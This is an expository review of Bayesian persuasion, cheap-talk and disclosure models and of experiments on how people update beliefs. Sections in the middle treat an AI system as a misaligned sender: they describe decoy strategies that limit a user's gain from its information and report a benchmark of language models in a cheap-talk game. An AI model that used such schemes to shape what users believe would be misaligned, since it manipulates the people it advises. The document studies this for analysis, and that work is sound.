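The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor. Information raises her payoff only if it sometimes makes her strictly prefer an action other than her default, and the prosecutor's incriminating result leaves her exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she could get even a little more evidence after that result, her payoff would rise.

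Her mistakes do change, from freeing 30 guilty defendants to convicting 30 innocent ones, but her payoffs treat the two errors as equally bad. If she instead thought convicting an innocent defendant was nine times worse than freeing a guilty one, she would convict only when at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor could then get only about 33 convictions, about three of them of innocent people. By her own measure, she would again be exactly as well off as if she had learned nothing.

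The guarantee that the judge does not lose by listening is an average over all her cases, and it covers only her. An innocent defendant, who would certainly have gone free without an investigation, now has a 3 in 7 chance of conviction. The judge's gain can also be zero, as it is here, even though full disclosure would have made every verdict correct. And the guarantee holds only for a Bayesian receiver; a judge whose inferences are biased can lose by listening. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer from this that if persuasion systematically harms its receivers, their rationality is probably limited.

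### A misaligned AI as the sender

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the prosecutor's game from one bit to a string of $n$ bits, with an AI system as the sender and a human user as the receiver. The AI knows the string and commits in advance to a scheme for what it will tell the user, though whether real systems can do so is a separate question. The user then guesses every bit. She earns 1 for each correct guess, and the AI earns 1 for each bit she guesses to be 1, whether or not she is right.

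Let $R_0$ be the number of bits that the user expects to get right from her prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any scheme that is optimal for the AI, she gets at most

$$\frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

This is halfway between $R_0$ and a perfect score, so a misaligned AI gives her at most half the improvement that a fully honest one could. She can get at least half the bits right by guessing the likelier value of each, so $R_0$ is at least $n/2$ and her payoff is at most $\frac{3}{2}R_0$.

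The proof begins by adding the two payoffs. On a bit whose true value is 0, the user earns 1 if she guesses 0 and the AI earns 1 if she guesses 1, so their total is always 1. On a bit whose true value is 1, their total is 2 if she guesses 1 and 0 otherwise. Their expected total over the string is therefore at most $n+P$, where $P$ is the expected number of 1s, so whatever the AI secures reduces the most she can earn by the same amount.

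Yachbes and Tardos use a decoy to show that the AI can secure a lot, which is the remaining step. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without telling her which is real. She gives each a probability of 1/2 of being real, so wherever either string has a 1, guessing 1 is at least as good as guessing 0. With the decoy, the AI gets at least the average of what it would get by being honest and what it could get if it could treat every bit as a separate prosecutor's case. An optimal scheme does at least as well, so subtracting this average from $n+P$ gives the bound.

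When the bits are independent, the AI can run the prosecutor's scheme on each separately, and the user gains nothing. Correlation can help her because a message about one bit also changes her beliefs about others, which makes it harder for the AI to leave each belief exactly at the threshold. The gain is small when the correlation is weak. If every string is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be under independence, she gains at most $\eta n$ correct guesses.

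Yachbes and Tardos also construct a six-bit case with a substantial gain. The user expects 3.1 correct guesses from her prior and 3.9 under one of the AI's optimal schemes, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The largest possible ratio therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave its exact value open. Five of the six bits start at exactly 1/2, so if the user breaks ties in the AI's favour, as the model allows, the AI gets five guesses of 1 by staying silent, and no scheme can get it more. The AI is thus indifferent between leaving her at 3.1 and raising her to 3.9, and the larger figure assumes that it chooses the scheme that is better for her.

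The figures 3/2 and 39/31 both concern the most the user might gain, so neither is a guaranteed gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The general argument about free information shows that her payoff can't fall below $R_0$. If she knows the scheme, her payoff is between $R_0$ and $(n+R_0)/2$, and it may be only $R_0$.

### Several senders with different aims

If the prosecutor leaves the judge's belief at exactly 50%, the judge would benefit from anything a second source could add. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition between misaligned AI systems would help a user as much as one perfectly aligned system would. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse. The user sees the rules, talks to the models and then acts.

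Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's own. Write $u$ for her payoff and $U_i$ for provider $i$'s, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,\theta) + c - u(a,\theta)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and state } \theta.$$

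The receiver's payoff function lies within $\varepsilon$ of the convex hull of the senders' payoff functions, apart from a constant shift. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each with an objective that combines good treatment with a bias towards one company's drugs. No model's objective matches the doctor's, but the biases cancel when the objectives are averaged.

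Their courtroom example shows how competition then helps. Two thirds of the defendants are guilty, and the judge earns 2 for a just verdict and 1 for an unjust one. The prosecutor earns the same as the judge if the judge convicts, and the defence lawyer earns the same as the judge if she acquits. Otherwise, each lawyer earns nothing. The two lawyers' payoffs therefore add up to the judge's.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The judge would convict without any evidence, so the prosecutor offers none. The defence lawyer mixes half of the guilty defendants with all of the innocent ones, and the judge acquits the whole group. She earns 5/3 on average, the same as if she had convicted everyone, whereas full disclosure would have earned her 2. Whenever full disclosure would raise the judge's payoff, it would also raise the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so at least one of them would gain from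 it. Here the prosecutor could double his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing everything. Once the lawyers take account of each other, no equilibrium leaves the judge with less than 2.

The general theorem follows the same logic. In any equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that an aligned AI would use, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise after such a switch. Since this average tracks the user's payoff to within $\varepsilon$, she is already within $2\varepsilon$ of what an aligned AI would give her. The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever provider makes it, which holds if any one of them could teach her the best action. Collina and colleagues drop this requirement when the user evaluates all the providers and then deals only with the best.

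### When the condition fails

The averaging condition fails if every medical model favours prescribing something over prescribing nothing, because no weighted average removes that shared bias. It also fails if the senders care only about which action the receiver takes, because their payoffs don't depend on the state, so no average of those payoffs can either. The original prosecutor, who earns the same from every conviction, is such a sender, and so is a salesman on commission.

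Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study sellers of this kind, each of whom knows only the quality of his own product. Suppose each of two products is good with probability 0.3, independently, and the buyer wants a good one. If both sellers are honest and she picks at random when both products are good, each makes a sale 25.5% of the time. If one seller switches to the prosecutor's scheme, his report is favourable 60% of the time. He makes a sale whenever it is favourable and his honest rival's product is bad, which happens 42% of the time. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium at this prior, and Teja and colleagues work out the priors at which it is.

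They also show that the buyer can get honest reports under any prior if she first commits to a rule for acting on what she hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a similar point about a single sender. If their judge could commit to acquitting unless she were certain of guilt, the prosecutor would do best to reveal everything, and all her verdicts would be correct. Much of the prosecutor's advantage therefore comes from being the only one who can commit.

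If some models' goals match the user's interests except for random error, adding more of these models helps. Collina and colleagues calculate how many independent models, each right on average, are enough to satisfy the condition. With ten actions, ten states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives 415 models, and the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough in practice because this is a worst-case calculation, but models that make the same mistakes don't count as independent.

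### What the experiments tested

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a combination of models can match a person better than any single model does. On 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, the "user" was a language model with a fixed prompt, and the misaligned AIs were the same model with 100 rewordings of that prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. On film ratings, where real viewers supplied the user's preferences, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. A plain average of the AIs did worse on the film ratings than the best single AI. In opinion surveys, combinations of nine language models also came closer to individual people's answers than any single model did.

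These results make the condition more plausible but don't establish it. The theorem applies only if the error is small for every action and state, but the experiments measured average error, which can be low even if a few cases are badly wrong.

To test the equilibrium result, the researchers computed outcomes in small games with up to six AIs, using payoff tables instead of language models. The user's payoff never fell below the predicted bound and sometimes equalled it. Adding a second AI often helped her considerably.

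### How rational the user has to be

Collina and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the user knows how every provider's model will converse, forms correct posteriors from all the conversations and uses the models optimally. They call for guarantees that don't rest on computationally implausible behaviour.

They also analyse a user who makes mistakes. She reports her current estimates honestly in each round and then chooses an action at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda v}$, where $v$ is the payoff she expects from that action. A higher $\lambda$ makes her more likely to choose the best action. With $k$ actions, this randomness lowers her expected payoff by at most $\ln(k)/\lambda$, which is less than 0.05 for ten actions and a $\lambda$ of 50. But she can err only in her final choice, and her beliefs must still be correct, which is the harder part for most people.

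This version also relies on long conversations. It requires the user's and the AI's knowledge to overlap, so that each piece of information is worth less to someone who already has the other. Even then, the formulas require about 600 trillion rounds to guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.1 with ten actions and a 5% chance of failure. Real conversations may converge far sooner, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover conversations of ordinary length.

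### Finding the equilibrium

All of these results assume that senders have already found their best schemes, which can be very hard. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) proves that even with one sender, computing his best expected payoff can be #P-hard when the receiver chooses among many actions with independent payoffs. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to difficult combinatorial problems.

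Yachbes and Tardos report that with several senders, finding one sender's best reply to the others is NP-hard. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) shows that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The proof uses only two senders and two states, though each sender may have many possible messages. The receiver in the proof is indifferent among her actions and breaks ties by a fixed rule, so the difficulty comes entirely from the competition between the senders.

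Hardness results concern the worst cases, and Collina and colleagues solved their small games without difficulty. Providers with large models and many possible conversations can't be sure of finding an equilibrium so easily, and the theorem's protection for the user doesn't apply until they do.

Some games also have several equilibria. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) considers three or more senders who all observe the same state, bear a cost for reporting and can't commit. It proves that an equilibrium exists in which they all tell the truth, but leaves open whether the senders would settle on it and whether a group of them could gain by deviating together.

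## What can a perfect Bayesian learn from a sender who has committed to nothing?

Without his commitment, Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor would get none of his 60 convictions. He would say "guilty" about every defendant, as the uncommitted sender in the urn game says "red" about every ball, so the judge would acquit everyone.

Even without commitment, an adviser who wants roughly what the receiver wants can tell her a lot, though never everything. Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk lets us calculate how much.

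### Why exact reports fail

Suppose a customer is deciding what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, $\omega$, is the state, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her adviser knows $\omega$ and sends her a message, and then she invests a share $a$. She loses $(a-\omega)^2$, so her best choice is the expected value of $\omega$ given the message. The adviser loses $(a-\omega-b)^2$, so he wants her to invest $b$ more than the right share. Both of them know his bias, $b$, which is 0.08 in this example.

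If she believed exact reports, he would report 0.48 when the right share is 0.40. She could allow for this by subtracting 0.08 from every report, but then he would report 0.56. Under any code in which each message reveals a single state, the adviser in state 0.40 does better sending the message meant for 0.48, so full revelation can't be an equilibrium.

This argument requires the possible states to be close together. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which the only possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the receiver's action then misses his ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. But if his bias is 1/8 or less, even the smallest exaggeration, claiming 1/4, overshoots his ideal by at least as much as the truth undershoots it, so he does no better by lying.

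### Why messages name intervals

On a continuous scale, any gaps between the customer's actions have to come from the messages. Suppose that in some equilibrium she responds to one message with $a$ and to another with a higher action $a'$. The adviser prefers whichever is closer to $\omega+b$, so there is a cutoff state $t$ below which he prefers $a$ and above which he prefers $a'$. The states that lead to any one action therefore form an interval, and she learns from his message only which interval the state is in.

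The actions also have to be at least $2b$ apart. At the cutoff, $t+b$ is halfway between $a$ and $a'$. The customer chooses $a$ only for states up to $t$, so $a$ can't be above $t$, and $a'$ must therefore be at least $2b$ above $a$. Only a limited number of such actions fit between 0 and 1. Wolitzky proves this for a wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but they gave a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

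With every state equally likely, the customer's best action is the midpoint of the interval. If $t_{j-1}$, $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$ are neighbouring cutoffs, the adviser is indifferent at $t_j$ when

$$t_j + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging, each interval must be longer than the one below it by exactly $4b$. The adviser is always tempted to claim the next interval up, and its midpoint has to be high enough to put him off. Because $N$ intervals must add up to 1, the length $\ell_1$ of the lowest satisfies

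$$N\ell_1 + 2bN(N-1) = 1.$$

For $b=0.08$ and three intervals this gives $3\ell_1 + 0.96 = 1$, so $\ell_1$ is about 0.013. Four intervals would need a negative $\ell_1$, so three is the most he can use:

| Interval | Length | Share she invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 0.013 to 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| 0.347 to 1 | 0.653 | 0.673 |

An adviser in state 0.30 wants her to invest 0.38. If he names the correct interval, she invests 0.18, which is 0.20 too low for him. If he names the top interval, she invests 0.673, which is 0.293 too high, so he tells the truth.

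Sobel shows that the sender can play any equilibrium of this model using only true statements, such as "the right share is between 0.347 and 1". These statements leave out some of what the sender knows, but they needn't be deceptive by Sobel's definition, because none of the other messages would have moved the customer closer to the truth.

### What the intervals are worth

Within an interval of length $\ell$, the customer's mean squared error is $\ell^2/12$. Weighting each interval by its probability, which is also $\ell$, gives

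$$\frac{0.013^3+0.333^3+0.653^3}{12} \approx 0.026.$$

Without a message she would invest 0.5, with a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The adviser's three messages reduce her error by about two thirds, and most of the remaining error comes from the top interval.

The adviser's expected loss is about 0.033, which is the customer's loss plus $b^2$. If he could commit to reporting the exact state, his loss would be only $b^2$, or 0.0064, so he would choose to commit. The customer would also be better off, unlike the judge, who gained nothing from the prosecutor's commitment.

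The best equilibrium has seven intervals at a bias of 0.01 and only two at 0.12. Once the bias reaches 0.25, there is only one interval, so the sender's messages convey nothing.

### More than one equilibrium

Talk may convey nothing even when the sender's bias is small. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, like the one in the urn game, in which the receiver ignores the sender's words because they don't depend on the state.

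At a bias of 0.08 there is also an equilibrium with two intervals, of length 0.34 and 0.66. Her error is then 0.027, hardly worse than with three intervals, because the adviser uses the third message in only 1.3% of cases.

Crawford and Sobel show, under further assumptions that hold in this example, that before the sender learns the state both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. This doesn't explain how they would arrive at it. Chen, Kartik and Sobel later proposed a test, described by Wolitzky, which an equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would not gain from being able to reveal it. A sender with an upward bias has no reason to pretend that the state is 0, so the receiver should believe him if he says it is.

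In state 0 the adviser wants an investment of 0.08. If he could credibly confess the state, he would get 0, which is 0.08 from what he wants. The two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.17, which is 0.09 away, so he would rather confess and the equilibrium fails the test. Babbling fails by much more. The three-interval equilibrium gives him 0.007, which is about 0.073 away, so he prefers it to confessing and it passes.

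### Sellers who only want a sale

In *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) gives two necessary conditions for talk to be meaningful. The sender must want the receiver to do different things in different states, and their interests must overlap to some extent. A salesman on commission seems to fail the first, since he wants a sale whatever the facts are.

A seller who has committed to nothing can still inform a buyer if he has two products. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a buyer will take at most one of two goods. Her values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only she knows her value for buying nothing. If the seller tells her which good is better, she buys it with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if he says nothing useful. He earns the same from either good, so he has no reason to name the wrong one.

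The sender's honesty depends on his being indifferent between the two sales. If he had small private reasons to prefer one, those reasons could determine what he said. Wolitzky therefore doubts that such equilibria are robust.

### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces disclosure models to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). These models give very different results from cheap talk models.

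Suppose that the adviser has a document proving the right share, which he can show or keep back but can't forge. Suppose also that his interests are further from the customer's than before, and he wants her to invest as much as possible. If she treated silence as no news, she would invest 0.5 whenever he showed nothing, so he would show the document whenever it proved a share above 0.5. Silence would then imply a share below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. He would therefore also show any document proving more than 0.25, which would lower the average implied by silence to 0.125. The same reasoning repeats until silence implies a share of 0. She therefore learns the exact share, even though the adviser has committed to nothing and she would learn nothing from his word without the document.

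She must be sure that he has the document. Since a 1985 paper by Dye, economists have studied what happens when she isn't. If the adviser has proof in only 75 cases out of 100, whatever the state, then in equilibrium he shows it when it proves a share above 1/3 and otherwise stays silent. He is silent in 50 cases. In 25 of them he has no proof, and the right share averages 1/2. In the other 25 he is hiding proof of a share below 1/3, and the right share averages 1/6. The average over all 50 is 1/3, so she invests 1/3 when he is silent, and he has no reason to move his cutoff.

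Half of the silent advisers are hiding something, and she can't tell which half. Even if an adviser has proof 99 times in 100, her remaining doubt lets him safely hide anything below about 0.09. The unravelling also requires her to know what he wants and to follow every step of the argument, and real readers may not.

### A sender who can run extra tests in secret

Drug companies are partly committed senders. They register some trials in advance and must report them, but they can run others later and withhold bad results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a study of 4,209 trials whose results were due to the US Food and Drug Administration. Only about 41% were reported within the required year.

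Dai and colleagues model a sender who commits to one public test. He then learns how many further tests he can run, runs any he likes in private, and discloses whichever results he chooses, but he can't fake a result. They ask when he can still do as well as a fully committed sender.

If the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender can run, he can always prove that he has hidden nothing by running that many worthless tests and disclosing them all. As with the adviser's document, the difficulty arises when she doesn't know what he could have found.

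When she doesn't know, the answer depends on the beliefs that his best public test would produce. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if he would not gain by proving to her any of the states she still thinks possible. The prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge either certain of innocence or exactly 50% sure of guilt. In the first case he has nothing left to prove, and in the second she already convicts, so he gains nothing by proving more. Both beliefs are credible, so there is an equilibrium in which he keeps his 60 convictions, however many secret tests she thinks he might run.

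The problem arises when she has a middle option. Suppose she chooses 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals her choice. She chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and 3 if it is at least 2/3. If her prior is below 1/3, a committed sender would use a test that sometimes raises her belief to exactly 1/3, so that she chooses 2.

Suppose six cases have that result, two good and four bad, and half of all senders can run one more test. Those senders would learn the state and disclose it only if it was good, raising the receiver's choice to 3. On average, this removes one good case. Only one of the five remaining cases is good, so when the receiver hears nothing more, her belief that the state is good falls to 1/5 and she chooses 0. The scheme no longer works, and in every equilibrium of this example the sender gets less than he would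 with commitment.

The general theorem covers games in which states and actions are ordered from low to high and the sender prefers higher actions. If his best public test produces only credible beliefs, some equilibrium gives him the full commitment payoff. Every equilibrium gives him less if that test produces a belief that isn't credible and the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run. In the proof, a sender with an extra test can copy a sender without it, then use the extra test to reveal the state when that helps him. Each extra test therefore raises his payoff by at least some fixed amount on average, and if enough different numbers of tests are likely, these gains would add up to more than is possible in the game.

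At least one equilibrium gives the prosecutor 60 convictions. If the judge thinks there is no upper limit on his secret tests, there is another in which she assumes the worst about any evidence short of proof. His public test then reveals everything, and he gets 30 convictions. Arieli and Stewart (2025) reach a conclusion more favourable to senders, but under their weaker definition of equilibrium a receiver can disbelieve conclusive evidence that she didn't expect to see, which is hard to accept in a perfect Bayesian.

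### Is an AI adviser committed?

Yachbes and Tardos, and Collina and colleagues, treat an AI system as a sender whose scheme the user knows in advance. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, argue that cheap talk is the better starting point. Language models usually answer after seeing the relevant input, and they can't bind themselves to a policy that an outsider can verify.

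The second reason is stronger. Kamenica's school also grades its students after seeing their work, yet its public grading policy still commits it. A trained model whose weights and instructions stay the same follows a fixed rule, so a company that releases one might count as a committed sender. But users can't see what the rule is, and the company can change the model's instructions without telling them. Cheap talk therefore seems to fit a single conversation with an unfamiliar system, while the persuasion models seem to fit a system that outsiders have tested at length and that its owner can't secretly change.

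Hasani Balyani and colleagues turned the Crawford–Sobel game into a benchmark. They told a language model the state, its bias and both players' payoffs, and asked it for one short message. They used five levels of bias, 200 states and three kinds of prompt, which either were neutral, told the model to maximise its payoff, or stressed honesty. The pre-registered run made 12,000 calls to four models. They later added four reasoning models and more prompts, bringing the total to 39,569 calls.

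They measured informativeness on a scale from 0, where messages reveal nothing, to 1, where they identify the state to within a twentieth of the range. These are the averages for seven models, leaving out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls:

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Informativeness in that equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
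| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They typically reported the state plus their bias, such as 0.48 when the state was 0.40. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game often over-reveal too.

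Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning never did. The formula is probably in the training data, so these results don't show that any model derived it. When the number given was impossible, only Gemini 3.5 Flash went back to the true intervals more than rarely, in 9% to 35% of messages.

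The original scoring missed this ability. It recorded "Interval 7" as the number 7 and an interval starting at 0.51 as 0.51, so GPT-5.5 appeared to divide the scale in two, although 80% of its messages followed the exact seven-interval solution. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the scoring and also checked the text of the messages directly.

These results don't show that the models are honest. The receiver in the benchmark is a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so if a model adds 0.08, the procedure subtracts it again. Against such a receiver, the sender loses only 0.0064 by revealing the state but would lose 0.033 in the three-interval equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness didn't benefit the sender in their setting and that they can't say what the models would do where it did. The benchmark also can't settle the dispute about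 commitment, because its receiver in effect knows the sender's rule, and a sender who could commit would also reveal everything in this game.

A customer who takes the number at face value would invest 0.48, the amount a sender with that bias wants, when she should invest 0.40. Her squared error would be 0.0064, about a quarter of a perfect Bayesian's in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

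## Do people read evidence and advice as the models say?

A customer who invests 0.48 because her adviser said 0.48 has misjudged the adviser. She might also be bad at weighing evidence of any kind. Experimenters can separate the two problems by observing how people update on evidence when nobody is trying to persuade them.

### Balls and urns

In the usual task, the participant sees two bags. One holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and the other holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws a red ball from it and asks how likely the bag is to be the mostly red one. The right answer is 70%. Because the participant knows the prior and how the evidence arose, a wrong answer looks like a mistake in updating.

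Researchers often describe the answers with a rule from a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether. For two states $A$ and $B$ and a signal $s$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)} = \left(\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the signal occurs in state $A$ than in state $B$. The second is the prior odds. For a Bayesian, both exponents are 1. Someone with $\beta$ below 1 treats the evidence as weaker than it is (under-inference). Someone with $\alpha$ below 1 treats the prior odds as closer to even than they are (base-rate neglect). Taking logarithms makes the rule linear, so researchers can estimate both exponents by regression.

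When the sender in the urn game calls a quarter of blue balls "red", the word "red" has a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds of red are 1/2, so a Bayesian who hears "red" reaches odds of 2, or a probability of 2/3. With $\beta=1/2$ and $\alpha=1$, the odds are 1 and the probability is 1/2. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the probability is 0.74.

Together, the two errors can move a belief in the wrong direction or too far. Suppose someone with $\beta=0.7$ and $\alpha=0.8$ starts 90% sure of $A$ and sees evidence that favours $A$ by 3 to 2. Her belief should rise to 93%, but it falls to 88.5%, because discounting the prior lowers her belief by more than the new evidence raises it. If the evidence had favoured $B$ by 3 to 2, her belief would have fallen to 81% instead of 86%, an over-reaction even though she under-infers from this signal too.

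In his 2019 review of these experiments, Daniel Benjamin finds that both exponents are below 1 on average. For the simplest version of the task, with two states and two possible signals, he lists about 500 treatment groups from 21 papers and calls under-inference "by far the dominant direction of bias". But when participants in those papers saw a single signal, it was always at least as strong as a draw from a bag with a 60:40 split.

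### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people make the opposite mistake when the evidence is weaker than that. They showed 500 participants one card from either a green deck with more spades or a purple deck with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. The decks were equally likely, and the proportions of the suits varied widely.

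Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the move depended too little on the strength of the evidence. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the average answers. If $S$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, participants behaved as if it were

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}.$$

This formula implies the following beliefs:

| Correct belief | Average belief on the curve | The $\beta$ that Grether's rule would need |
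|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.7 |

No single $\beta$ fits every row. An experimenter who uses only strong signals will conclude that people under-infer, and experimenters had mostly used only strong signals.

Augenblick and colleagues propose that the errors arise because people know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how much it should count. If you know only that a poll is good for a candidate, it makes sense to respond as you would to a typical good poll, which is too much for a weak poll and too little for a strong one. Consistent with this, the errors were larger among people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning and among those with less practice at the task. A second experiment with unequal priors found the same pattern, along with modest base-rate neglect.

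The 2023 draft also includes a treatment in which participants could buy signals. They bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. When they received several signals at once, they responded too little to how many there were.

Card decks make the task look like a maths exam, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at various points in an imaginary game. The fans over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and under-reacted to baskets in the fourth, which are strong evidence. They switched from over-reacting to under-reacting in the third quarter.

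### Testing beliefs without knowing the right answer

Nobody knows the correct probability that the stock market will be above some level in three months. Augenblick and colleagues get round this with a consequence of Bayes-plausibility. Let $\pi_0$ be a belief before some news and $\pi_1$ the belief after it. Because a Bayesian's posteriors average to her prior,

$$E[(\pi_1-\pi_0)^2] = \pi_0(1-\pi_0) - E[\pi_1(1-\pi_1)].$$

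The left side measures how far beliefs move, and the right side measures how much the news reduces uncertainty. In the urn game with one blue ball in four called "red", the receiver's belief moves from 1/3 to either 2/3 or 0, with equal chances, so expected movement is 1/9. Her uncertainty also falls by 1/9 on average, from 2/9 to 1/9. The equation fails for someone whose beliefs swing back and forth without becoming more certain.

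The researchers applied the test to over 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Months before an option expired, the probabilities implied by its price moved too much for what traders were learning. In the last two weeks they moved by the right amount or too little. Early news is usually weak evidence about the final price and late news is strong, so these results fit the card experiment. They are harder to interpret than the experiment, because prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. Still, they make it hard to attribute the pattern only to the small sums at stake in experiments.

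### More than two possibilities

Results from two-state tasks also poorly predict how people behave in three-state tasks. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), participants chose among two to eleven bags. They generally under-reacted, as usual, when there were two equally likely bags, but most over-reacted when there were three, whatever mix of colours the bags held. Over-reaction grew with each increase in the number of bags.

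In their example, an asset is either good, with a 70% chance of a price rise, or bad, with a 30% chance. After a rise, an investor who began at even odds should be 70% sure that the asset is good. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, and all five types are equally likely, a price rise should move the probability that the asset is good only from 20% to 28%, because the intermediate types can easily produce a rise too. People tend to give the good type too much weight, because it best matches a price rise and so draws their attention.

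Ba and colleagues therefore combine two limits. People attend mainly to the states the signal brings to mind, which produces over-reaction, and they process what they attend to imprecisely, which produces under-reaction. In the simplest tasks, the second effect is larger. The two limits together fit the data much better than either does alone.

They also varied the prior. Even with only two states, participants under-reacted to evidence for what they already thought likely and over-reacted to surprising evidence. Base-rate neglect produces the same asymmetry in Grether's rule, as the example with a 90% prior showed, so we can't tell from this result alone which mechanism caused it.

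Complexity doesn't always cause over-reaction. A later experiment in *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2025) removed the cues that make one state stand out, and people then under-reacted more in the complex setting than in the simple one. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers a broader account, in which people start from a guess about how much this kind of news usually matters and adjust it too little for the particular case.

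These accounts differ, but none supports a general rule that people are stubborn or that they are gullible. To predict which error someone will make, we need to know how strong the evidence is, how many explanations are available, and whether one stands out. Senders often have some control over all three.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In ordinary life, people rarely get a single piece of evidence from a single source. Several newspapers may carry the same agency report, and a reader who treats their stories as independent evidence counts the report several times. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in an experiment they published in 2019.

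Their participants estimated an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate of it. Participants in the main treatment saw A's estimate directly, but the other three came through intermediaries, who each reported the average of A's estimate and one other. Suppose A's estimate is 80 and the rest are 40. The participant sees 80, 60, 60 and 60. If she averages these, she gets 65. But she knows how the intermediaries work, so she can recover the original estimates, which average 50. Averaging what she sees gives A's estimate five-eighths of the weight, when it should get a quarter.

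Many participants neglected the overlap, and their estimates swung too far towards the repeated signal. Others corrected for it almost fully, so an average would describe neither group well. The difficulty was apparently in noticing that a correction was needed, since most participants had the mathematical skill to make it, and their answers improved a great deal when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying independent estimates.

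This matters for claims that having many sources makes people better informed. Ten outlets that repeat one press release give a Bayesian no more information than one outlet would, but they could leave a reader who treats the reports as independent almost certain.

### When the adviser has something to gain

In a communication game, the receiver must also work out how the sender chooses his messages. She can fail at this even if she is good at inferring an urn's contents from the balls drawn.

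The early cheap-talk experiments support the main prediction of Crawford and Sobel's model, that more information gets through when the players' interests are closer. According to Fréchette and colleagues, a 1995 study by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji was the first to test this, and it found the predicted effect. In 2006 Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang varied the sender's bias in a similar game and again found that communication fell as the bias grew. But senders told receivers more than any equilibrium allows, and receivers trusted them too much. In a 1999 experiment modelled on a market with fraud, the theory predicted no trade with or without talk, yet allowing sellers to talk led to more trade, partly because buyers believed them.

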